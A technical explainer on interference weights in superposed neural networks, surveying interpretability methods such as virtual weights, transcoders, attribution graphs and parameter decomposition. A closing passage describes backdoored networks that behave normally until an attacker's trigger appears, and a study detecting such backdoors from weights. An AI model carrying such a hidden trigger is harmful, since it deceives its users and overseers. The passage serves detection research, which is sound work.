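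The smallest case has two features, with values $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and one dimension to store them in. The network can store $x_1 - x_2$, then read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both readings are correct. If both are active, the smaller value is read as 0 and the larger one is reduced by the smaller.

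Suppose each feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the other, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when active. If the two features share the dimension, the average squared error is $p^2/3$. Storing only one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an error of $p/3$. For features that are active on 5% of inputs, sharing the dimension makes the error 20 times smaller.

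It is harder to show that large language models do the same, because nobody has a list of their true features. Superposition would explain why many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### How overlap creates connections

The fixed term $d_i\cdot e_j$ between two transcoder features is an example of a virtual weight: the product of the direction that one feature writes and the direction that a later one reads. The network doesn't store this number anywhere, but behaves as if the two features had a connection of that strength. If the stream is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation $a_i$, then, ignoring normalisation, the input to feature $j$ is

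$$\sum_i a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j) + b_j.$$

Ideally, each reader would have virtual weights of zero on every irrelevant feature. To see why overlap rules this out, take $n$ features with directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and give each one a reader that reads along the feature's own direction. If $n$ is at least $d$, the average squared virtual weight between different features cannot be lower than

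$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

Training can choose which features overlap, but it cannot bring the average below this value. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical virtual weight between different features is at least 0.20. With a million features in 768 dimensions, it is at least 0.036. But a million features form half a trillion pairs, and if their directions were random, the largest overlaps would be about 0.25. Sorting such a model's virtual weights by size therefore brings up the most extreme of these accidental overlaps.

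A weight matrix between two layers has the same problem. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah described how the weights between features end up in superposition along with the features. Suppose feature $i$ in one layer should excite feature $j$ in the next with a weight of $w$. The matrix that does this also connects every feature $k$ that overlaps with $i$ to every feature $l$ that overlaps with $j$, with a weight of

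$$w\,(u_i\cdot u_k)\,(u_j\cdot u_l),$$

where each $u$ is a feature's direction in its own layer. If $w$ is 2 and the overlaps are 0.4 and 0.3, features $k$ and $l$ get a connection of 0.24, although the network may have no use for one. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight: a virtual weight that exists because directions overlap, and that is irrelevant or harmful to what the network does.

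### Five features in two dimensions

Five features can share a plane if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found this pentagon in networks trained to store five equally important, rarely active features in two dimensions. Each feature has an overlap of $\cos 72° = 0.31$ with each of its two neighbours and $\cos 144° = -0.81$ with each of the other two.

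The features are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, so feature 1's neighbours are 2 and 5. A ReLU neuron meant to detect feature 1 has input weights that point in that feature's direction and a bias of $-0.35$. The table shows its response when every active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Input to the neuron | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$ | 0.65 | Yes |
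| 2 | $0.31 - 0.35 = -0.04$ | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | $-0.81 - 0.35 = -1.16$ | 0 | Yes |
| 2 and 5 | $0.62 - 0.35 = 0.27$ | 0.27 | No, feature 1 is absent |
| 1 and 3 | $1 - 0.81 - 0.35 = -0.16$ | 0 | No, feature 1 is present |
| 2, 3 and 5 | $0.62 - 0.81 - 0.35 = -0.54$ | 0 | Yes |

An output of 0.65 instead of 1 does no harm, because later weights can scale it up. Errors occur only when more than one feature is active. When only one is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, and the bias removes the small positive interference from a neighbour.

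The virtual weight from feature 2 to the neuron is 0.31 on every input, but its effect depends on what else is active. Suppose features 2 and 5 are each active on 5% of inputs, and ignore the other three. With the same weights, the neuron never fires wrongly if 2 and 5 never occur together, fires wrongly on 0.25% of inputs if they occur independently, and fires wrongly on 5% if they always occur together.

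Interference weights are sometimes used. When feature 5 is active, turning on feature 2 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 0.27, so on that input feature 2 does affect the neuron and makes its output less accurate. Interference can also help. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the output is 0.96, which is closer to the true value of 1 than the 0.65 that feature 1 produces alone. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that networks can benefit from this by arranging features that tend to occur together so that their overlap strengthens the signal.

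Training also affects which features overlap. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks represented features that occur together in perpendicular directions when there was room, and in similar directions when there wasn't. Features that never occur together tended to overlap, usually with a negative dot product. In a larger network with two sets of features that tended to occur as groups, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular. If language models behave the same way, we should expect strong virtual weights between features that never occur together, since overlap between them causes the least interference.

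Costa and Tolooshams built this dependence into a measure of interference in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026). They multiply the overlap between two features by how often both are active, and by the average product of their activations when they are. Suppose that average product is 4. Two features with an overlap of 0.8 that are both active on one input in 100,000 score 0.000032. Two features with an overlap of 0.1 that are both active on 5% of inputs score 0.02, which is 625 times as much.

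Among sparse autoencoders trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the most constrained designs selectively reduced overlap between features that were active together. The study measured how much two features interact in the autoencoder's reconstruction, but not whether the interaction does any harm.

### A toy model with known connections

To study interference weights, it helps to have a network whose real connections are known in advance. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used one that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions:

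$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The virtual weights are the entries of the 100 × 100 matrix $U = W^\top W$. To copy a feature, an output needs a connection only from its own input, so only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights are needed. The researchers published the work as an informal note and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

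They separated the two kinds of weight by setting one entry of $U$ at a time to zero and measuring the change in the network's loss. Removing a real weight raises the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves it about the same or lowers it. They edited the written-out table $U$ because changing any number in $W$ would alter many virtual weights at once.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two tables entry by entry. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight in one did not predict the same entry in the other. They had stopped training early because the results at that point looked more like those from a one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied in 2023. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still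 disagreed.

Comparing two networks in this way needs no activations, but using the comparison to find interference in a language model would require training a second copy and matching the features of the two. Interference weights can also be similar in both networks. When Olah and colleagues tried other toy models, two training runs sometimes produced the same arrangement of features. And if training places features according to which of them occur together, two networks trained on the same data may produce similar interference for that reason.

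The copying task is also too easy in one respect. All its real connections should have the same strength, which makes them stand out. In the one-layer language model, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had real and interference weights of similar sizes. To reproduce this, the researchers trained a network to compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

with 128 features in 16 dimensions and every entry of $v$ set to $-0.1$. They divided the features into eight blocks of 16 and allowed connections only within a block. About a tenth of the possible connections there were present, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights.

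In the trained network, the sizes of the real and interference weights overlapped heavily, so any cutoff high enough to exclude the interference also removes some real connections. This result depends on the set-up, though. Olah and colleagues found it hard to get two networks that showed this overlap without also settling on identical or completely different arrangements, and they could not make the pattern last until training fully converged.

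In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder model and found the same pattern, but it appeared reliably only when they kept the matrix that compresses the features fixed instead of training it. They also pointed out that removing weights one at a time ignores interactions between them. In the five-feature example, the neuron wrongly outputs 0.27 when features 2 and 5 are both active. Removing either neighbour's weight corrects the error completely, so this method attributes the whole error to each weight, even though removing both corrects no more than removing one.

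They therefore ranked all the weights, kept a given number from the top, and set the rest to zero all at the same time. With their best ranking, removing the worst weights lowered the network's loss, so some of the interference had been harmful and didn't simply have no effect.

### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues offer two ways to define an interference weight. One compares the network with an imaginary larger one in which every feature has its own dimension. Its weights are the ideal weights $U^*$, and interference is whatever is left over:

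$$U = U^* + U_{\text{interference}}.$$

The second definition is based on each weight's effect in the network as it is. A weight is real if setting $U_{ij}$ to zero raises the loss by more than a small threshold (0.0001 in one test), and interference otherwise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses this definition to measure interference in a trained transformer.

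The first definition splits a weight into parts, while the second puts the whole weight in one category. If the ideal weight is 1 and the compressed network has 0.7, the first definition counts the missing 0.3 as interference. The second counts the whole weight as real if removing it makes the network perform worse.

A connection can also be real by one definition and not by the other. In the five-feature example, the ideal weight from feature 3 to the neuron is zero, so the actual weight of $-0.81$ is pure interference by the first definition. This weight stops the neuron from firing wrongly when features 2, 3 and 5 are active, but it also stops the neuron from detecting feature 1 when features 1 and 3 are active. If the first combination is common and the second never occurs, removing the weight raises the loss, so the connection is real by the second definition. If the frequencies are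 reversed, the weight is harmful.

Neither definition gives a test that uses weights alone, because the ideal weights must be trained on data and a loss is an average over inputs. Both also require a lot of computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs. The first definition would require training a weight for each pair, and the second would require testing the loss separately for each. Researchers could still apply the definitions to a small sample of weights and use the results to check methods that need less computation.

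Compressed sensing cannot always recover the ideal weights from the compressed ones. This technique can often recover a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few sums of them, but here it would require the compressed weights to be sums of contributions from the ideal ones. Olah and colleagues give a simple case in which they are not. Two features, stored in one dimension with opposite signs, both need to double. A single weight of 2 doubles both, since it turns $x$ into $2x$ and $-x$ into $-2x$. Adding a contribution of 2 for each feature would wrongly give a weight of 4.

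### Features that are never active together

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked for interference in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The virtual weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ therefore adds up everything that $s$ writes before $t$ reads:

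$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read. This covers only the direct route through the stream at a single token. Feature $s$ might also affect $t$ through attention heads or through other features.

One feature in this model promoted the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. These connections may have been interference, or the researchers may have missed their purpose. When the researchers accounted for how often the features were active together, using a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution, many more of the top connections made sense.

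They then ran a broader check, reported in an appendix. They sampled 1,000 features that had appeared in their explanations of how the model does addition, with equal numbers from each layer. For every connection into or out of these features, they checked whether the two connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data. If not, they called the weight unused.

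This test makes sense for positive weights because transcoder activations are never negative, so a positive weight can only push the later feature up. If the later feature is off while the earlier one is on, it would also have been off without the earlier one, other inputs being equal. So if two features joined by a positive weight are never active together in the sample, removing the earlier one would not have changed the later one through this connection on any token in the sample.

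Most of the weights were small, and the smallest were often unused. In many size ranges, fewer than 10% of weights joined features that were ever active together. This is roughly what one would expect of unrelated features. The largest transcoder for this model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 of them active on each token. At that rate, an average feature is active on about 1,300 of 150 million tokens, and two such features have about a 1% chance of ever being active on the same token if they occur independently.

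Large positive weights are more informative, because a strong positive connection should help switch the later feature on. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion were unused on this text. A wiring diagram drawn from only the strongest positive connections would therefore still include many unused ones.

The researchers say the result suggests interference but is not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which some of these connections matter. If the earlier feature was active 1,300 times and the later feature was never active at the same time, the connection is probably unimportant on text of this kind, but the check shows very little if the earlier feature was active only twice. The sample also began with features involved in addition, so the proportion may differ for other features. Turner,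 Wu and Batson later wrote that the check was done on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original appendix reports it for the 18-layer model.

Many large negative weights also joined features that were never active together, but this is not good evidence that the weights were unused, because a negative weight can be what keeps the later feature off. Suppose the later feature would receive an input of 3 from the rest of the network, and the earlier feature has an activation of 4 and connects to it with a weight of $-2$. The total input is $3 - 8 = -5$, so the later feature stays off.

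Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress features that lead the model to say it cannot answer. A filter that discards connections between features that never occur together could discard connections like these. To find out whether a negative weight is unused or is suppressing the later feature, a researcher can switch off the earlier feature and see whether the later one becomes active.

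## Combining weights with activations to measure use

Researchers can combine a connection's strength with how often and how strongly real inputs activate the features it joins. This tells them more than checking whether the two features are ever active together, which gives only a yes or a no. Several measures combine strength and activation this way, and those that need more computation test more directly whether the network's output depends on the connection.

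### Average contributions

The cheapest measure is the virtual weight $V_{st}$ from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, which needs no data. Ameisen and colleagues multiply it by an average over a dataset to get the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_s\,\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\big].$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two features' activations on a token, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 if feature $t$ is active and 0 otherwise. On each token, $s$ adds $V_{st}\,a_s$ to $t$'s input directly through the residual stream. ERA is the average of these amounts, counting tokens where $t$ is inactive as zero.

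A feature's weak activations often have little to do with its main meaning. The target-weighted version, TWERA, therefore counts a token for more if $t$ is strongly active there:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

Suppose that $t$ fires with a strength of 4 on 1% of tokens and 0.5 on another 1%. Three earlier features connect to it, and each has an activation of 5 whenever it is active.

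| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Active together with $t$ | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | On the 1% of tokens where $t$ is strong | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.2 | On the 1% of tokens where $t$ is weak | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Feature A has 15 times the virtual weight of B, but it scores zero because it never contributes while $t$ is active. ERA gives B and C the same score, while TWERA scores B much higher because B is active when $t$ is strongly active.

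For the game-name feature in Anthropic's 18-layer model, TWERA kept a link with a feature for ultimate frisbee and dropped many unrelated connections. But it also gave high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights. TWERA therefore does more than filter out large unused weights, and its ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. Both measures, like the virtual weight, cover only the direct route.

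Data can also help more simply, by narrowing down the features. Ameisen and colleagues ran their models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Much of the confusion had come from features with no role in addition, and most of the raw virtual weights among the remaining features made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features that detect a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and from features that detect 7 plus 8.

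### The problem of inhibition

ERA and TWERA are both zero on any token where the later feature $t$ is off, so they miss negative weights that keep it off. In the earlier example, where a contribution of $-8$ turned an input of 3 into $-5$, the connection's score is zero. The score gets closer to zero as $s$ suppresses $t$ more reliably.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson deal with this by calculating what the later feature would have done without the connection. If $h$ is the feature's input and $\sigma$ its activation function, the effect of the connection on a given token is

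$$\Delta a_t = \sigma(h) - \sigma(h - V_{st}\,a_s).$$

With a ReLU, the example gives $\sigma(-5) - \sigma(3) = -3$, which is the suppression that ERA misses. The calculation takes longer because the weight is inside the nonlinear function. Researchers can't multiply it by a single average at the end, so they have to repeat the calculation for every token on which the earlier feature is active.

Even this correction misses redundant inhibition. If two features each contribute $-8$ and the total input is $-13$, removing either one leaves the input at $-5$. The later feature stays off, so the correction assigns no effect to either connection, although removing both would switch the feature on.

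### Effects on the output and on the loss

A connection may strongly affect a later feature that hardly affects the output. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore estimate how much each connection changes the model's predictions, a measure they call Fisher effectiveness. Let $a$ be the list of amounts that a connection adds to the logits on a given token, and let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

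$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance across the vocabulary, with each possible token weighted by its probability. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's predictions with and without the connection.

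For a weight $w$ that feeds a single logit $j$ from a source with activation $s$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A contribution of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125 nats. A contribution of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores only 0.00045 nats, because that token remains very unlikely with or without it. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the network makes the token it promotes very unlikely. The measure also takes fairly little compute for these weights, since the average doesn't involve $w$ and one pass through the data is enough for all of them.

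Effectiveness has no sign, so it can't separate connections that improve predictions from those that make them worse. Helpfulness does this by measuring the average change in the model's loss when the connection is removed. For a weight that feeds one logit, the change on a given token is exactly

$$\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j\text{ is the correct token}).$$

Removing the contribution of 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.27. The loss rises by 0.62 nats if the token was correct and falls by 0.38 if it was wrong, so the weight reduces the loss on average if the token is correct more than 38% of the time. If the token is correct 50% of the time, as the model predicts, the average benefit is 0.12 nats, close to the effectiveness of 0.125. If the token is never correct, every positive contribution to it increases the loss.

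Effectiveness better measures whether the network uses a connection, since the network can regularly use a connection that makes its predictions worse. Helpfulness measures whether that use improves predictions on the training data. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. It also takes a lot of compute for weights that affect attention or internal features.

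### Every connection in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson applied these measures to a transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to write out in full. It has a residual stream of 256 entries and one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. They trained it on English text and code with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation, so every path through the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices.

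They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added its errors back, and multiplied out all the connections. Each input consists of a token and a position, which gives 5,120 possible inputs.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21 |
| Inputs to logits, through attention heads | 84 |
| Inputs to transcoder features, directly | 21 |
| Inputs to transcoder features, through attention heads | 84 |
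| Transcoder features to logits | 17 |
| Pairs of inputs, in attention scores | 105 |

These total about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The expansion gives each pair of endpoints its own number, but it adds no information.

After reading "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". The last token it read is "IN", and the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson argue that training would not have produced such a large weight if it could have set each virtual weight separately.

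The connection does little damage, because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking those connections by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capital letters. This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because the path runs directly from a token to a logit, both of which have an obvious meaning.

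Sometimes the largest weights are the right ones to look at. In one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest positive weights promote the full stop used in East Asian writing and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, while the strongest negative weights suppress Latin-alphabet tokens. Those large positive weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness changes little. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful connections remain among the most effective.

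A third feature shows that looking at only one kind of connection can be misleading. It fires on line breaks in blocks of code that declare one item after another. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, the line-break token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. A researcher who looked only at the direct weights might conclude that the feature tracks position.

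Position also reaches this feature through the attention heads, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Across 271 passages, when the direct input from position rose by 1, the input through attention fell by 0.993. The two inputs together came to at most about 30% of the amount needed to switch the feature on. Most of the useful input comes through attention from earlier code tokens such as "public". Line breaks and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the negative direct weights keep the feature off at the other whitespace tokens. These inhibitory weights were among the most effective, which researchers could see only because the measure accounts for features that a connection keeps off.

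To see how common such cases are, Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The size of the virtual weight separated helpful from harmful weights much less consistently.

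### Why removing interference is not enough

The team then deleted the least effective virtual weights and measured the loss on text held back from training. Deleting 45% of all virtual weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, deleting 70% raised it by about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. The full model had a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Deleting the same number of virtual weights by size, smallest first, raised the loss far more. But the 15% left after the largest deletion was still about 50 million of the 331 million weights, and keeping only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, made predictions much worse.

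A better measure of importance would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and about 13% had no measurable effect. Many of the averages are so close to zero that their sign is uncertain, so the 47.6% figure doesn't mean that half the weights do important work. Still, tens of percent of the weights were clearly helpful. The benefits are also very unequal. When the weights' separate effects are added up, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss by about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

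Some of the helpful weights are therefore dispensable. The team estimates that keeping the top 2.4% of weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and keeping the top 13.6% would preserve 99%. Those estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing many together. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

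Turner, Wu and Batson think the remaining difficulty comes from the units they chose. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can come before any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. This rule takes a million weights to write as connections between individual tokens, but only one to write as a connection between the two groups. Each of the million weights may help, and none is interference, so no filter can find the simpler description by deleting weights.

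The exact percentages may not carry over to other models. This one was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. More training might remove some harmful connections or cause the model to use more of its weights. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, so a different transcoder could give different totals.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

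Explaining a single prompt is a simpler way to avoid most interference, and Olah and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying attribution graphs. On any token, only a few hundred of a transcoder's millions of features are active, and the rest contribute nothing, however large their virtual weights. Interference between active features remains, but it is part of how the model processed that prompt.

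To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values they had on the prompt. Apart from any bias, each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

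The number $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$, both directly through the stream and through attention heads. Suppose an earlier feature has an activation of 5, and a head would pass on 0.5 per unit if it attended fully to that feature's token. If the token gets 60% of the head's attention, the feature contributes $5\times0.6\times0.5=1.5$. On another prompt where the token gets 10%, the same activation contributes 0.25. A connection in the graph therefore applies only to the prompt it was computed on, unlike the fixed term between two transcoder features.

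Features also affect each other through intermediate features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each contribution and rescale the contributions to each feature so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the table of these shares, the total influence along chains of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The entries of $A^2$ cover two-step routes, those of $A^3$ cover three-step routes, and so on. The researchers keep the features and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features, and the share of behaviour explained falls by about a fifth.

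For the sum $36+59$ in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the resulting graph shows several routes to the answer. Some features compute its last digit, 5, while others estimate its size, and together they favour 95. Other researchers can build such graphs for public models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports that in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 80% of the prompt's influence on the output passes through features, and the rest through the transcoder's errors.

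The graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what heads passed on but not why the heads attended where they did. When the model turned "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" into the acronym "NDAG", the word "National" seemed to have little influence, perhaps because its main role was to direct attention. Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by recording how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, then applying their breakdown of attention scores to that head. ACC++ also traces attention on single prompts, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to find the features that queries and keys match.

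Kamath and colleagues had to change their method to record each head's contribution, because the number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They used sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. As a result, connections through MLPs are no longer linear, and an attribution may hold only for small changes around the prompt being studied.

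Inhibition is a problem here too, because the graphs normally include only active features. If a feature for a well-known person keeps the "can't answer" features off, those features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", where the features stayed active. This works when researchers already suspect what the model is suppressing. Otherwise they would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features for those that a small change could switch on.

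### Testing attributions by intervention

Attributions describe the replacement model with some of its parts held fixed. An intervention changes a feature in the original model and measures the result, so it can show that the original works differently. In the addition example, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the features for the last digit and left the estimate of size mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92. The model answered 91, so the graph identified the separate routes but did not fully predict the answers.

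In a more systematic test of graphs for 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the relative change in later features. The average rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of removing it was 0.72. Features with more influence in the graph therefore usually had larger effects in the model, though the correlation doesn't account for the direction of those effects.

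Part of that agreement is built into the experiment. With attention held fixed, changing one feature must change the input to the next by an amount set by the weights, so testing a direct connection reveals little. Indirect effects are a better test. If the graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, then suppressing A should also weaken C, but the set-up doesn't guarantee this. The experiments also can't test whether changing a feature would have redirected attention.

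A stricter test applied the same change to the replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged over further layers, especially in size. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for a short chain of steps than for a long one.

Interventions can also be misleading. Setting a feature to zero often had little effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently set features to negative multiples of their original values. This can show that a route exists, but it exaggerates how much the model depends on that route. Other components may also compensate for a change. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from changing their attention.

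Interventions on attention can still confirm explanations that researchers couldn't test with earlier graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), it answers "grand" (large). The new method traced this answer to heads whose attention depended partly on features for opposites at the attending token. Suppressing those features made the model favour "petit" and its synonyms instead.

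### Learning which weights each input needs

Transcoders may imitate a layer's outputs without working in the same way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this risk by dividing up the model's own weights. Their method, from the interpretability company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

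Each part reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. This resembles the singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. The parts can therefore match features in superposition.

The method uses data to determine how to divide the weights into parts. For each token, a second network estimates every part's causal importance $g_c$, a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A part with an importance of 1 is therefore left unchanged, while a part with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates to keep the output the same with as little total importance as possible. It tests both random combinations of multipliers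 and combinations found by searching for those that change the output most.

Allowing any combination of removals is a strict requirement. Removing both of the toy network's opposing neurons leaves its output unchanged, but removing only one would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues would therefore count both neurons as important, even though the output doesn't depend on the information the neurons receive. The requirement also rules out a trivial solution in which a separate part reproduces the right output for each training example, which would fit the data perfectly without explaining anything about the model.

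Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, but the method used only about 10,000 and needed an average of 205 for each token. Transcoders given more capacity tend to split features into narrower ones, whereas this method left its extra capacity unused.

One part of the second layer's query weights responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but the model usually uses that response only if a word such as "it" or "there" came before. In "she is", the query part responds, but the keys contain nothing for it to match, so removing the query part makes little difference. In "there is", it matches a part of the key weights that responds to "there", and the head's attention changes. The weights show that the two parts can interact, but whether they do depends on the text. The match is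 rather crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A second experiment shows that an explanation can leave out most of the computation. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that could produce this prediction alone and found six. Some carried information about the princess's gender, and others responded to the verb "lost". When the researchers removed everything else, the probability of "her" rose to 90%.

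The six parts were enough to produce the answer, but they did not account for how the full model reached it. Partly restoring some of the other parts, in the most damaging combination a search found, lowered the probability to below 0.05%. A search that guarded against such combinations found 150 parts, and the probability stayed at 44% in the same kind of test. Many of the extra parts probably suppress other predictions. An explanation that keeps only what is needed for the right answer will tend to miss this inhibition.

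The method is still approximate. Randomly reducing the unimportant parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84 nats, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training computation. Removing every part with an importance of 0.5 or less raised the loss to 3.02 nats, which the original had reached after 8%. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their method had a better trade-off than transcoders between accuracy and the number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both for the same objective.

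They also used the parts to edit the model. They picked a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked with limited side effects, which supports their account of what it does. However, they chose an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects.

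Longer searches find more damaging combinations of changes to the parts that the method labeled unimportant. After 20 steps, these changes shifted the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps, by 40 nats. Some of the damage probably comes from parts that the method mislabeled. But perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because a long enough search can combine the small interference effects of thousands of unused parts into a large effect that would never occur in the intact model.

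## How far analysis without data can go, and what analysis with data misses

Measurements of activations cover only the inputs that someone ran, so they can miss behaviour that only other inputs cause. A network with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a word that an attacker chose. If the test data lack the trigger, the connections that respond to it look unused. But those connections are in the weights whether or not anyone finds the trigger, which is the strongest argument for analysing weights without data.

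In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about tiny transformers, with about 2,000 parameters, from their raw weights, such as whether they had dead neurons. The training networks had harmless faults but no backdoors. They then turned the model's answers into a suspicion score. For the standard kind of backdoor, a backdoored network scored higher than a clean one in 93% of comparisons, and across four kinds it did so in 81%. A hand-made statistic matched this score on the standard kind but did worse than chance on a fainter one.

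At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, the method also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, more than 95% of the flagged networks would be clean. The method detects statistical side effects of a backdoor, not the mechanism.

### What attention heads could do

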